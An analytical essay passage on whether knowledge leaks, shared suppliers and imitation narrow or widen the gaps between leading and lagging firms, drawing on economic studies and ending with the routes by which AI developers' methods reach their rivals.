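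Investors who own shares in two rival firms gain when either does well, so they have a reason to encourage the firms to share information. The Cornish investors and Silicon Valley's venture capitalists are both examples. Aoki and Takizawa describe the venture capitalists as passing information between young firms, particularly while standards were taking shape. Hanson thought such owners would also tolerate a wider gap between their firms, and neither case settles whether the extra sharing outweighs that effect. In Cornwall, sharing was plentiful while the gap widened.

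### Has information become leakier?

Hanson thought information had grown leakier over thousands of years, and there is good evidence for part of the industrial period, though no survey covers the whole span. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, studied 46 major new products in the United States. At the turn of the twentieth century, later competitors began to enter almost 33 years after a product's launch, on average. For products launched from 1967 to 1986, the average was 3.4 years. Agarwal and Gort conclude that the interval shrank mainly because knowledge and skills moved more easily between firms, and that growing markets also contributed.

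This is a very large change in the direction Hanson expected. But a firm can enter a market with a much worse product, so the gap in quality may not have shrunk as quickly. Mansfield also found that technology had begun to cross borders faster. About 75 per cent of the technologies that American multinationals transferred to subsidiaries in developed countries in 1969–78 were less than five years old, compared with about 27 per cent in 1960–68. However, most of this technology moved within companies, which gives rivals more places to look but doesn't ensure that they learn anything.

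The evidence since the 1980s is less favourable to Hanson. The average of 15 months in Flanders falls in the middle of the range Mansfield reported for American firms, even though email and the web arrived in between. The samples are too different, and the Flemish one too small, to rule out a moderate change in either direction, but if digital communication had greatly sped up leaks in general, the effect would probably have shown up. American firms have also made growing use of secrecy, perhaps in response to leaks, which suggests they were not simply accepting them.

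Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates argue in *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (2023) that the spread of knowledge from leading firms to followers has slowed. Since about 1980, American industries have become more concentrated, new firms have become rarer and productivity gaps between firms have widened. Akcigit and Ates modeled competition between leaders and followers in each industry and compared several possible causes of these trends, including lower corporate taxes, larger research subsidies and higher entry costs. In the model, the slower spread of knowledge explained more of the pattern than any other cause they compared. They also point to the growing share of patents held by the largest firms, which may use them to keep competitors away from useful ideas.

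Their case is indirect because they infer the slowdown from its apparent effects rather than observing how soon firms learn about each other. A cause that the model leaves out could produce some of the same trends. Still, a slowdown would explain several developments at once, and the leak surveys do not contradict it. The surveys measure when a rival finds something out, while the flow of knowledge in the model also depends on whether the rival is able and allowed to use it. A follower could still hear of a leader's method within 15 months, as in Mansfield's day, but take longer than before to match it.

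## How does needing each other's inputs keep one competitor from pulling away?

A follower that would take years to match a leader's method can sometimes buy part of it instead, if the two firms share a supplier that can sell the follower a component or machine developed for the leader. Hanson described a different effect, in which suppliers share the winner's gains. This helps a follower only if it is one of those suppliers. A leader that needs a rival's inputs may also have a reason to keep that rival in business.

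### Who gets the winner's money

Suppose a mower maker's new design would earn it 100 more than before with the best engine on the market, but only 20 more with the next best. A deal with the builder of the best engine therefore adds 80. If the two firms split this equally, the builder makes a profit of 40 and the mower maker keeps 60. The builder's profit depends on how hard its engine is to replace. If the mower maker could earn 80 more with the next best engine, the deal would add only 20, and the builder would get 10.

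The effect of the 40 on the race depends on who the builder is. Suppose every firm in the race spends its profits on improving its products, and the money is equally useful wherever a firm spends it.

| Who builds the engine | Spent on improving the leader's mower | Spent on improving the rival's mower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The rival | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| A neutral firm that pays its profit to shareholders | 60 | 0 | 60 |
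| A neutral firm that improves an engine both use | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| A firm that serves only the leader and improves its engine | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The gap shrinks most when the leader buys its engine from the rival, because the leader then has 40 less and the rival has 40 more. Buying from a neutral builder reduces the gap only by leaving the leader with less to invest. If the builder serves only the leader and puts its profit into a better engine, that profit improves the leader's mower, and the gap is as wide as if the leader had made the engine itself.

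Only the supplier's profit narrows the gap, not its total sales. If the rival builds engines for 30 and sells them for 40, it gains 10 and the gap is 50. If the engine is so hard to replace that the rival gets more than 50 of the 80, the rival gains more from the round than the winner does. But success may also strengthen the leader's bargaining position, because a leader that becomes a supplier's largest customer can demand discounts that smaller rivals can't get.

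### A better supplier for everyone

Suppliers can also help a leader's rivals when they invest in making a better part at the leader's request and then sell the same part to other customers. As the mower engine example in the small model showed, this narrows the gap only if the weaker firms gain proportionally more. They might gain more, for instance, if the leader could already import good parts while its rivals had to use poor local ones.

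There is good evidence that domestic suppliers to foreign-owned firms become more productive. Earlier research had failed to find such gains among domestic firms in the same industry as the foreign-owned ones. In *Does Foreign Direct Investment Increase the Productivity of Domestic Firms?*, Javorcik (2004) studied firms in Lithuania and found evidence of gains in the industries that supplied foreign-owned firms. Such studies usually infer who supplies whom from trade between industries, which is a poor guide. In Costa Rica, industry-level links predict less than 1 per cent of the actual links between firms.

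That figure comes from Costa Rican tax records covering nearly all substantial sales between registered firms. *The Effects of Joining Multinational Supply Chains* (Alfaro-Ureña, Manelici and Vasquez, 2022) used these records to follow 3,697 domestic firms that first sold to a multinational between 2010 and 2015, and compared them with firms that started at other times or never did. Four years later the new suppliers were 4 to 9 per cent more productive and employed 26 per cent more workers. Firms that won a large order from the government, a big domestic company or an exporter did not develop in the same way, so the gains probably came from more than extra demand. In surveys, suppliers and multinationals reported better management and higher-quality products.

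Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues found that in the year a firm began supplying a multinational, its sales to other customers fell by 19 per cent, apparently because it could not expand quickly enough to serve them all. Four years later those sales were 20 per cent higher than before, but most of the growth came from new buyers, who tended to be larger, and the suppliers had replaced more of their old customers than other firms did. A follower that shares a supplier with the leader may therefore have trouble getting parts at first, and a small follower may lose its supplier.

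A study of clothing manufacturers in Bangladesh comes closer to measuring what competitors gain. In *Local intermediate inputs and the shared supplier spillovers of foreign direct investment*, Kee (2015) used 350 firms' lists of their three main local suppliers to match domestic firms with foreign-owned firms that bought from the same suppliers. After the European Union removed its duties and quotas on goods from Bangladesh in 2001, some of the foreign-owned firms expanded, and the domestic firms that shared their suppliers began making a wider range of products and became more productive. This was true even of domestic firms that did not export to the EU, so the new access cannot have helped them directly. Kee's summary, *The local benefits of foreign investment* (2014), credits shared suppliers with a quarter of the growth in domestic firms' product range from 1999 to 2003 and a third of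 their productivity gains.

These effects are large, and they are probably causal because the EU's decision had nothing to do with any particular firm's suppliers. But they measure only how much the domestic firms improved. The foreign-owned firms were growing at the same time, so the gap between the two groups could have narrowed or widened.

### Suppliers that carry know-how

A supplier can pass on what it learns from one customer even if its product stays the same. One of the Bangladeshi suppliers, a zip manufacturer, told Kee that it shared with its other clients what it learned from foreign clients about product requirements and fashions. Volkswagen gave its suppliers in Portugal the software for its just-in-time delivery system, and other local carmakers then adopted Volkswagen's inventory practices through those suppliers.

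The best-documented case is the copper wiring inside computer chips. Chipmakers used aluminium for this wiring for thirty years. Copper has about 40 per cent less electrical resistance, which allows faster chips, but it contaminates silicon and is very hard to etch. IBM worked on the problem from the 1960s and solved it by etching the wiring pattern into an insulating layer, coating the grooves with a protective barrier, filling them with copper by electroplating and polishing the surface flat. IBM kept the details secret until it announced the technology in September 1997, and it shipped its first copper chips a year later.

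Lim (2000), in *Basic Research, Applied Research, and Innovation in the Semiconductor and Pharmaceutical Industries*, used patents, publications and about two dozen interviews to trace how the copper method spread. Two Taiwanese manufacturers, TSMC and UMC, started work on copper in mid-1998 and were shipping copper chips by the end of 1999, although they had published nothing on it and their copper teams had little experience with it. They learned mainly from the companies that sold them their machines. TSMC worked closely with Applied Materials, the largest equipment maker. UMC was an early customer of Novellus, which had developed a copper-plating machine with IBM. Each machine performed only part of the process, so Novellus and three other equipment makers formed an alliance to offer a complete set.

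All the commercial copper processes of the time used IBM's basic method, so the firms did not each develop it independently. But TSMC and UMC had not fully caught up by the end of 1999. They used copper only for the top two layers of wiring, while IBM used it for six, and IBM had fewer defective chips. Before 1997, knowledge had spread mainly through universities, departing IBM employees and Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers, rather than through equipment suppliers. These suppliers mattered most for firms that started late, reducing IBM's lead over them to between one and two years.

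Whether a supplier passes on a customer's information depends partly on how the customer pays. *Revenue Sharing and Information Leakage in a Supply Chain* (Kong, Rajagopalan and Zhang, 2013) models a supplier that sells to two competing shops. One shop knows how strong demand will be and orders first, so the supplier can infer demand from the size of its order. The supplier can profit by telling the other shop. If the shops pay a fixed wholesale price, the supplier earns money on every unit it ships, even if the second shop's order drives down the retail price. If the supplier receives a share of the shops' revenue instead, a lower retail price reduces its income too, so it has less incentive to leak.

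The model covers information about demand, which loses its value quickly, so its result may not carry over to manufacturing methods. If it does, a deal that shares the leader's gains with a neutral supplier could also make the supplier more discreet, and the rival would lose a source of information without receiving any of the money. Leaders can also protect themselves by telling suppliers less. Kong and colleagues' survey, *Information Leakage in Supply Chains*, discusses models in which firms withhold information because they fear a supplier will exploit it or pass it to competitors.

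### Needing rivals to survive

Suppose a leader could ruin a rival and gain 30 a year from its customers, but would lose 50 a year until it replaced the parts the rival makes. If finding a replacement takes one year, the leader ends that year 20 worse off and recovers the loss within the next. If it takes ten years, the leader has a net loss of 200 and needs almost seven more years to recover it. Dependence therefore protects a rival only while its inputs are hard to replace. Even then, it only gives the leader a reason to keep the rival in business, and the leader's own products can still move further ahead.

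Motorola and AMD, which both made processors, became dependent on each other through a July 1998 deal meant to last seven years. Motorola agreed to give AMD its copper technology in return for AMD's methods for making flash memory, with no money changing hands. AMD had begun its own copper work around 1995 and shipped copper processors in June 2000, about a year after Motorola. This exchange itself narrowed the gap because each firm needed the other's know-how.

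A firm can also need its rivals to buy from the same suppliers. IBM bought only a small share of the world's chipmaking equipment, and Lim reports that some of its employees realised in the mid-1990s that copper machines would be cheaper if other chipmakers bought them too. In Malaysia, a local company sold a special resin to Panasonic for fax machines and to small firms that made cutter knives. When Panasonic closed its factory, the remaining orders were too small for the supplier to continue, and the knife makers had to buy more expensive resin from abroad. Panasonic did not compete with the knife makers, but a leader that drove its rivals out of business could lose a supplier for the same reason.

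A firm that needs a rival's input may buy the rival instead, which can reduce the number of competitors. In 1997 Novellus wanted a method for laying down the thin layers beneath the copper, so it bought the division with that expertise from Varian, another equipment maker.

### Britain and its neighbours

Hanson's historical example was Britain. He thought its early start had brought it little advantage over the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained more relative to outsiders. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of income per head fit this fairly well over a century but not over fifty years. British income was about 1.4 times the Western European average in 1820, 1.6 times in 1870 and 1.4 times again in 1913. Between 1820 and 1913, the Western European average rose from about twice that of Asia outside Japan to more than five times. The early figures are rough,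 and Britain had begun to industrialise well before 1820, but it seems to have pulled further ahead of its neighbours for about two generations before they partly caught up.

It is harder to credit interdependence for this catching up, because Britain also depended heavily on places that did not catch up. On the eve of the American Civil War, most of its raw cotton came from the American South. The trade made planters rich without turning the South into an industrial rival. Similarly, a neutral engine builder can take part of the winning mower company's profit without improving any other company's mower.

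Continental Europe gained more from British know-how and machines. Britain banned skilled craftsmen from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843, but neither measure worked well. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building spinning machines in what is now Belgium by about 1800. After the export restrictions ended, Lancashire's machine makers, which had grown by equipping British mills, sold openly to mills abroad.

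Access to the same machines did not make all those mills equally productive. In *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?*, the economist Gregory Clark (1987) compared cotton mills around 1910, when many countries used similar equipment. One worker in New England did as much work as about 1.5 in Britain, 2.3 in Germany or nearly six in India or China. Britain's neighbours seem to have caught up because they could obtain its methods and use them well. The example therefore supports Hanson's argument about leaks more than his argument about mutual dependence.

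### When suppliers widen the gap

All of these effects depend on suppliers serving the leader's rivals, but the leader can pay them not to. Suppose the leader would earn 100 if it alone had the best engine. If a rival had the engine too, the leader would earn 60 and the rival 20. Without the engine, the rival would earn nothing. The leader would therefore pay the engine's builder up to 40 for an exclusive contract, while the rival would pay at most 20 for access. The leader can outbid its rival because competition lowers the two firms' combined profit from 100 to 80.

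IBM imposed a similar restriction for copper chips. Its 1995 agreement with Novellus listed companies, including Intel, to which Novellus could not at first sell the new machine. In 2000, Intel did not expect to ship copper chips until 2002. This doesn't show that the ban delayed Intel, which said it had chosen to get the same performance from aluminium with better insulation and was also developing copper technology with Applied Materials. Exclusive contracts hurt excluded companies most when no other supplier is nearly as good.

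A leader can also buy its supplier. In the mower example, it would then keep the whole 100 instead of paying out 40, and could choose whether to keep selling engines to its rival. It might practice foreclosure, which means refusing to supply a rival or supplying it late, in small quantities or at a very high price. Suppose the leader makes a profit of 10 on each engine it sells to the rival and 50 on each of its own mowers. Cutting the rival off pays if more than one in five of the rival's lost customers switch to the leader. If each extra mower sold is worth another 50 to the leader in the next round, it pays if more than one in ten switch. Foreclosure is therefore more tempting when advantages compound, so supply is less reliable in the races where followers most need it.

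A supplier that competes with its customers can also learn from their orders. An engine builder that makes its own mowers will know the size and power of a rival's next model before it goes on sale. The leak helps the builder catch up if it is behind, but widens the gap if it is ahead.

Governments can cut off inputs as well. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, and that a state with legal power over a hub can deny others access (the "chokepoint effect") or observe what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. The United States obtained SWIFT's data to track terrorist funds after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks that were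 under European sanctions.

A state can do this only if the hub is hard to bypass and the state has laws and agencies that can control it. A large share of trade is not enough. Semiconductors have several such hubs. Estimates by Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues suggest that chipmakers learn a great deal from foreign producers, probably because chip designers and equipment suppliers work with factories in several countries. Goldberg and colleagues stress that firms share this knowledge deliberately and can withhold it from particular countries.

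A chokepoint can hold back foreign competitors while domestic ones continue to share suppliers, so gaps between competitors may narrow within a country and widen between countries. Firms that lose access also have a strong reason to develop their own inputs. They are likely to fall behind while they do so, but if they succeed, the state controlling the chokepoint loses its leverage and the leader's suppliers lose customers.

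## When does copying fail to narrow the gap, or widen it?

A follower can have full access to a leader's methods and suppliers and still fall further behind. Hanson assumed that firms that copy the best end up closer to it, as does most research on business strategy. *Reconceptualizing imitation* (Posen, Ross and colleagues, 2022) lists several beliefs behind this view, including that imitation is easy and that only weak firms do it. *Revisiting the imitation assumption* (Posen and Martignoni, 2018) challenges the view most directly, using a computer model to show that imitation can increase the differences between firms.

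### Copies that succeed and copies that fail

Posen and Martignoni compared firms that enter an industry by copying the market leader with firms that enter without copying anyone. An imitator adopts some of the leader's practices, then learns from its own experience, which refines the practices it copied and fills the gaps in what it knows. Imitators were more likely than the other entrants to catch up with the leader, but also more likely to end up far worse off than if they had not copied.

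Suppose the leader's mower scores 100, and firms that design their own mowers score from 50 to 70, averaging 60. If these firms copy the leader instead, half might reach 100 while the other half end up at 20. Their average is still 60, and the leader no longer leads the runner-up, but the gap between the best and worst firms has grown from 50 points to 80.

Whether copying helps or hurts an imitator depends on what it learns afterward. Suppose the leader's mower has a light blade that works well only with a fast engine, and the engine's settings are secret. An imitator that copies the blade can match the leader if it then works on the engine and finds the right settings. If it keeps its slow engine and spends its time adjusting the blade, it may end up with a worse mower than if it had designed everything around the slow engine from the start. Posen and Martignoni name the imitator's focus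 of attention as one of two key factors behind this risk.

Whether copying narrows the gap also depends on how much of the leader's practice outsiders can observe. Suppose a design consists of 20 yes-or-no choices that work only in the right combination, and an imitator has time for 100 trials. If the imitator can see 15 of the leader's choices, only 32 combinations of the rest are possible, so it is certain to find the right one. If it can see only ten, 1,024 combinations are possible, and its chance of success is about 10 per cent.

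Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery put early American manufacturers in this position. Balachandran and Clement (2024), in *Partial Imitation of Competitors due to Asymmetries in Internal Interdependencies*, describe how the Boston Manufacturing Company copied the parts of English power looms that people could learn about by observation and improvised the rest. The company succeeded, which is partly why we know about it. Firms whose improvised machines failed are less likely to appear in the record. Posen and Martignoni's model shows that copying can widen the spread, but not how often this happens.

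### When the parts of a design depend on each other

Copying can fail even if the leader hides nothing. In *Imitation of complex strategies*, Rivkin (2000) modelled strategies that differ in how many elements they have and how much those elements interact. He left out the usual barriers to imitation, such as scarce resources and hostile responses by the leader, to see whether complexity alone could protect a successful firm.

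Copying can fail to narrow the gap when the leader's strategy has many interacting elements. Calculating the best strategy then takes an impractical amount of work, so followers must use simpler methods. A firm that changes one element at a time and keeps whatever helps soon reaches a design that no single change can improve, even though much better designs exist. A firm that instead tries to copy the leader's whole strategy does much worse if it makes even small mistakes.

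Suppose a follower has a 90 per cent chance of copying each of 20 choices correctly. On average, it will get 18 right. If each choice contributes separately and equally to the result, the follower will achieve about 90 per cent of what the leader does. But if the design works only when all 20 are right, the follower's chance of success is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. For an even chance of success, it would need an almost 97 per cent chance of copying each choice correctly.

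A leader that copies its own methods, for instance to open a second factory, faces the same problem but makes fewer mistakes. In the table, the rival copies each choice with 90 per cent accuracy and the leader with 99 per cent.

| Choices that must all be right | Rival's chance of success | Leader's chance of success | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 9 |
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 36 |
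| 20 | 12% | 82% | 70 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | 60 |
| 200 | almost 0% | 13% | 13 |

The leader's advantage is greatest when its product is moderately complex. Rivals can copy a simple design almost as well as the leader can, and neither can reliably copy a very complex one. *How Much to Copy?* (Csaszar and Siggelkow, 2010) reports that Rivkin found the same pattern in a later model. A leader with a moderately complex product can therefore expand while its imitators are still trying to get their first copy right.

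Real designs are rarely all-or-nothing. Posen, Yi and Lee (2019), in *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies*, model a design as separate modules, each of which adds to performance only if every choice in it is right. If 20 choices form four modules of five, a follower that copies each choice with 90 per cent accuracy achieves 59 per cent of the maximum on average. It would average 12 per cent if all 20 choices had to be right for the design to work at all, and 90 per cent if each choice contributed independently.

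A follower can also correct its mistakes if trials are quick enough. If it knew that exactly two of its 20 yes-or-no choices were wrong, it would have 190 possible pairs to check. That could take nearly 16 years at one trial a month, but only about six months at one a day. Complexity therefore protects a leader much better in industries where testing a design is slow.

The time available also affects how much a follower should copy. Csaszar and Siggelkow simulated firms that could copy different numbers of a high performer's practices. Among similar firms with interacting practices, the amount of copying that worked best in the long run worked worst in the short run. Copying helped partly by disrupting firms' old habits and starting a new search for improvements, and a race may end before such a search succeeds.

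### Choosing what and whom to copy

Rivals that copy the same leader may become less like each other. Southwest Airlines' low-cost methods, which included flying a single type of aircraft, using secondary airports and charging for extras, were easy to see and had no legal protection. Many airlines imitated Southwest, but Balachandran and Clement note that the imitators copied different parts of its strategy and ended up with a range of business models.

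Balachandran and Clement argue that a firm avoids copying a practice if it can't predict how that practice will fit with its other practices. They tested this on professional teams playing the video game *Dota 2*, in which each player fills a role and chooses a character, or "hero", for it. The tournaments assigned opponents roughly at random, so teams did not choose whose methods they saw up close. A team was much more likely to copy the hero that recent opponents had used in a role if that role interacted with the others in a similar way on both teams. This similarity mattered less if the player had long experience with their teammates or communicated with them a lot.

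This is good evidence about what teams copy, because the matchups were close to random and the choices were easy to observe. It doesn't show that partial copying made the teams' results more unequal.

Firms also have to decide whom to copy. Posen, Yi and Lee compared copying the best firm with benchmarking, which means combining practices that are common among the leading firms. Xerox used benchmarking in the late 1970s, when it borrowed methods from Canon, Fuji and other Japanese competitors. In the model, copying the best firm worked better if the same practices suited every firm, because bad practices sometimes spread from firm to firm and become common. Benchmarking worked better if firms served different markets, because the best firm's practices might not suit the follower. A leak about the industry's best performer can therefore mislead a follower whose customers want something else.

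### What a follower must already know

In the small model, every firm copies the same share of the leader's advantage. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1990 that firms differ greatly in how much they can copy. This ability, which they called absorptive capacity, includes recognising which outside information is valuable. Absorptive capacity depends mostly on what a firm already knows about related subjects, and much of that knowledge is a by-product of the firm's own research. This is consistent with the Yale survey, in which executives rated their own research as the best way to learn about rivals' products and processes.

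A firm that cuts its research budget will therefore also copy less well, so copying is not a cheap substitute for research. This matters most when each win helps fund the next. In the small model, if compounding widens every gap by 20 per cent a round, a follower that copies 20 per cent of the gap slowly catches up, because 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. Suppose a few bad rounds then force it to cut its research, and it can copy only 10 per cent of the gap. The gap now grows by 8 per cent a round, as in the earlier example, even though the same leaks are available.

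Cohen and Levinthal also noted that absorptive capacity accumulates. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to recognise important developments there, and so see no reason to start investing again. In König and colleagues' models, the spread can grow without limit if some firms never copy. Firms that lack absorptive capacity might end up in that position without choosing it.

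### Imperfect copies that overtake

Mistakes in copying sometimes help followers. In *The power of imperfect imitation*, Posen, Lee and Yi (2013) modelled followers with a limited ability to copy the market leader. These followers did better than perfect imitators would have, and occasionally one overtook the leader.

A perfect copy includes the leader's mistakes. Suppose a product depends on ten separate choices. The leader has the first six right, and a follower has the fifth to eighth right. If the follower copies everything, it scores six and loses two good choices of its own. If it copies only the first four, it scores eight and overtakes the leader. But if it copies only the last four, all of which the leader has wrong, its score falls from four to two. Partial copying can therefore help a follower pass the leader or leave it further behind, and the follower may not know in advance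 which choices are worth copying.

In the model in Denrell and Fang's *Competition, Shifting Leadership, and Industry Progress*, an industry improves less when everyone copies one dominant firm than when the lead changes hands. Firms in the model never experiment and can improve only by adopting the top performer's practices, one at a time. If one firm starts far ahead, the others all copy it and improve, but they also discard good practices that the leader lacks. Once those are gone, nobody can learn them. If the firms start out roughly level, the lead passes from one to another, so imitators pick up a wider variety of practices.

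In that model, copying narrows the gap but reduces later progress. The loss would be smaller in an industry where firms also do their own research, because one firm could rediscover what the others had discarded.

### Experiments with visible rivals

Boudreau and Lakhani (2014), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, ran a programming contest to see what happens when competitors can read each other's work. They recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a website for programming competitions, and randomly assigned them to three groups of similar size and skill. Each group had two weeks to write a program to analyse 100,000 genetic sequences quickly and accurately. In one group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the contest ended, although the rankings were public. In another, members could see all submitted code immediately. In the third, they could see it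 only in the second week.

| | Code hidden | Code visible in second week | Code always visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The best competitors finished much closer together when the code was always visible. The gap between the best score and the 90th percentile was 6 points, compared with 24 when the code was hidden. But the gap between the best score and the median was 89 points, compared with 58 when the code was hidden. The best program scored about nine times the median, up from about five and a half times.

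Lack of access can't explain most of the low scores. Of the 33 people who submitted programs in the open group, 30 had looked at other people's code, examining an average of 34 programs each. So at least a dozen people must have read rivals' code and still scored 11 or less. Some may have stopped looking before the best programs appeared, since four-fifths of the viewing happened in the first week. Others perhaps lacked the skill or time to use what they read.

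Openness also reduced effort and variety. Fewer people took part, and those who did reported working about 10 hours on average instead of 14. They tried fewer approaches, but every program in the open group used one whose best result anywhere in the experiment was above the median. The group got a better top score with less work because its members built on each other's progress instead of pursuing dead ends.

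Each set of rules was tested on only one group, so some of these differences could be due to chance, especially those in the median, which was highest in the group that could see code only in the second week. The payments also differed, with half of the open group's prize money going to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used. A company whose methods leak usually receives nothing from its imitators, so leaks in industry might discourage effort more than they did here.

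Studies disagree about whether groups find better solutions when members can easily see each other's answers. In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated people who copied their more successful contacts. Groups with many connections between members improved quickly but settled on one solution too soon, while groups in which information spread slowly found better solutions in the long run. *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) describes 256 online experiments on groups of 16 people, in which the well-connected groups did better, even on problems that should have favoured slow sharing. But in *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020), which used a data science competition, the groups with slower communication did better in every trial.

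Differences in how people copy may explain part of the disagreement. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) found that slow networks work better when people copy the most successful person they can see, while fast networks work better when people copy the most common solution. Commercial rivals mostly try to copy the best performer, so their situation is closer to the one where fast sharing does harm.

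It also matters whether people only copy or can build something new together. In the model in *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025), groups whose members only copied often did worse than people working alone, but well-connected groups did best when members mainly combined their ideas. This might explain why the open programming group's top results were so good, since its members could take a rival's working code and improve it.

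When people see each other's answers, the average solution usually improves but the best one gets worse, because fewer people look for something new. Brackbill and Centola's slow groups produced better top solutions than their fast ones. The gap between the best and the average can therefore shrink because followers improve or because the best solution gets worse. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) describe this trade-off in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* and find that groups whose members interacted only from time to time could largely avoid it. These studies mostly compare whole groups, and their members were not trying to drive each other out of business, so they are better evidence about variety than about one competitor's lead over another.

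### Why laggards gamble

A follower that can copy perfectly might still prefer not to if only the winner gets a reward, because staying just behind is then worth no more than being far behind.

Suppose a leader is 10 points ahead with one round left. A safe method, which both firms know, adds 5 points. A risky one is equally likely to add 25 points or take away 15, so it also adds 5 on average. If both firms use the safe method, the follower finishes 10 points behind and loses. If the follower uses the risky method instead, it is equally likely to finish 10 points ahead or 30 behind. Gambling is better for the follower, but it doubles the expected distance between the firms from 10 points to 20. The follower would even accept a gamble that was equally likely to add or take away 20 points, which gains nothing on average, because success would still put it ahead.

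Luís Cabral studied such races in 2003, and in 2007 he and Axel Anderson analysed a contest in which both sides continually choose how much risk to take. In their model, patient competitors play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. Under one further condition, both also take risks when neither has much of a lead, and one competitor quickly becomes dominant. A close race can therefore be unstable even if neither side has a compounding advantage.

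Leaks can help the leader in such a race. If the leader can see which risky method the follower has chosen and adopt it as well, both firms gain 25 points or lose 15, and the leader stays 10 points ahead. If the leader can wait for the result and copy only a success, it finishes 10 points ahead when the gamble works and 30 ahead when it fails. Hanson treats leaks as information that flows from the leader to the followers, but information can also leak from a follower that tries something new.

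A follower that is far enough behind may stop trying. In the example, if the gap were 30 points instead of 10, even a successful gamble would leave the follower 10 points short. Denrell and Fang review several models of research races and contests in which weaker competitors give up because they have little chance of winning. The leader then has fewer active rivals and may feel less pressure to improve.

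In most industries the second-best firm still earns a profit, so copying the leader and accepting second place can be a sensible plan. A trailing firm is more likely to gamble or give up when buyers all want the same product or when one win decides the contest.

### Have leading firms pulled away?

Data from ordinary industries support both sides. Liao, in *Laggards imitate, leaders innovate*, used surveys of nearly 8,000 Spanish firms over nine years. Liao counted sales of products new to the firm but not to its market as imitation, and sales of products new to the market as innovation. Imitation raised productivity more in firms that were far behind, while innovation raised it more in firms near the front. This is what we would expect if copying narrows gaps. The evidence is fairly direct because Liao measured imitation separately, whereas most earlier studies assumed that any firm that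 didn't innovate was imitating.

That assumption was wrong for about 26 per cent of the firms, which neither imitated nor innovated during the nine years, so imitation couldn't help them catch up. The productivity figures could also mislead. Liao measured productivity as labour productivity and imitation by sales, so a firm that sold more for some other reason could appear to have benefited from imitation.

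Internationally, the productivity gap between leading firms and the rest has grown. In a 2016 study for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal studied firms in 24 member countries. They compared the most productive 5 per cent of firms in each industry with the rest. From 2001 to 2013, output per worker in manufacturing grew by about 2.8 per cent a year at the leading firms and 0.6 per cent at the others. In services the figures were 3.6 and 0.4 per cent.

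The manufacturing figures imply that the ratio between the two groups grew by about 30 per cent over twelve years. But Andrews and colleagues identified the top 5 per cent again each year, so a firm that fell behind left the frontier group and a more productive one replaced it. The figures therefore show that the best firms of 2013 were further ahead than the best firms of 2001 had been, not that the same firms stayed in front and moved steadily away.

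One explanation is that methods now spread more slowly from the best firms to the others, as Akcigit and Ates inferred for the United States. But the gap could also have widened because leading firms began to make larger advances, even if followers still closed the same share of it by copying.

Digital technology may also have increased the rewards of winning. A company with the best software can serve millions more customers at little extra cost, which gives it more money for further development. Part of the apparent gain in productivity could instead come from higher prices, because researchers usually measure output by its sales value, so a firm that raises its prices looks more productive. Andrews and colleagues adjusted for this as well as they could and still found a widening gap. They also found that the gap widened more in service industries where governments had done less to open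 markets to competition, which suggests that weak competitive pressure on the lagging firms contributed.

In a later OECD study, published in 2020, Giuseppe Berlingieri and three colleagues examined the least productive firms in each industry. These firms tended to catch up, and those furthest behind grew fastest, but they caught up more slowly in industries that depended heavily on digital technology and skilled workers. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument, because a firm without the necessary skills would gain little from learning how the leaders work. The slower catch-up could equally reflect the cost of the equipment and staff that the leaders' methods require.

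## How do AI developers' methods reach their rivals?

Companies that build large AI models lose secrets in the same ways as other firms, through publications, departing staff and theft. Anyone who can use a model can also collect its outputs and train another model on them, a practice known as distillation. Each route passes on something different, so some leave a follower with much more work than others.

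| Route | What a rival gets | What the rival must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Ideas and test results | Working code, data and computing power |
| Open-weight releases | A finished model and its design | Hardware to run it, and data to improve it |
| Staff who move | Skill, and knowledge of what failed | Data and computing power |
| Distillation | Training data that reflects another model's abilities | A model to train, and further training of its own |
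| Theft | Anything from a design document to a finished model | Whatever the thief did not take |
| A new product's release | Proof that something is possible | The method |

### Papers and open models

Almost every large language model uses some version of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Anyone can read the paper, but building a competitive model from its ideas takes a great deal of computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

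Leaders also learn from followers' papers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with far less compute than the American leaders, published a method called GRPO that reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Companies with more compute can use GRPO too. Epoch AI points out that a trick that improves everyone's training efficiency equally does not shrink a tenfold difference in compute.

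Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. A rival can run the model, study its design and train it further, but usually doesn't get the data or code that produced it. The rival can therefore match the released model immediately, but doesn't learn everything it would need to build the next one.

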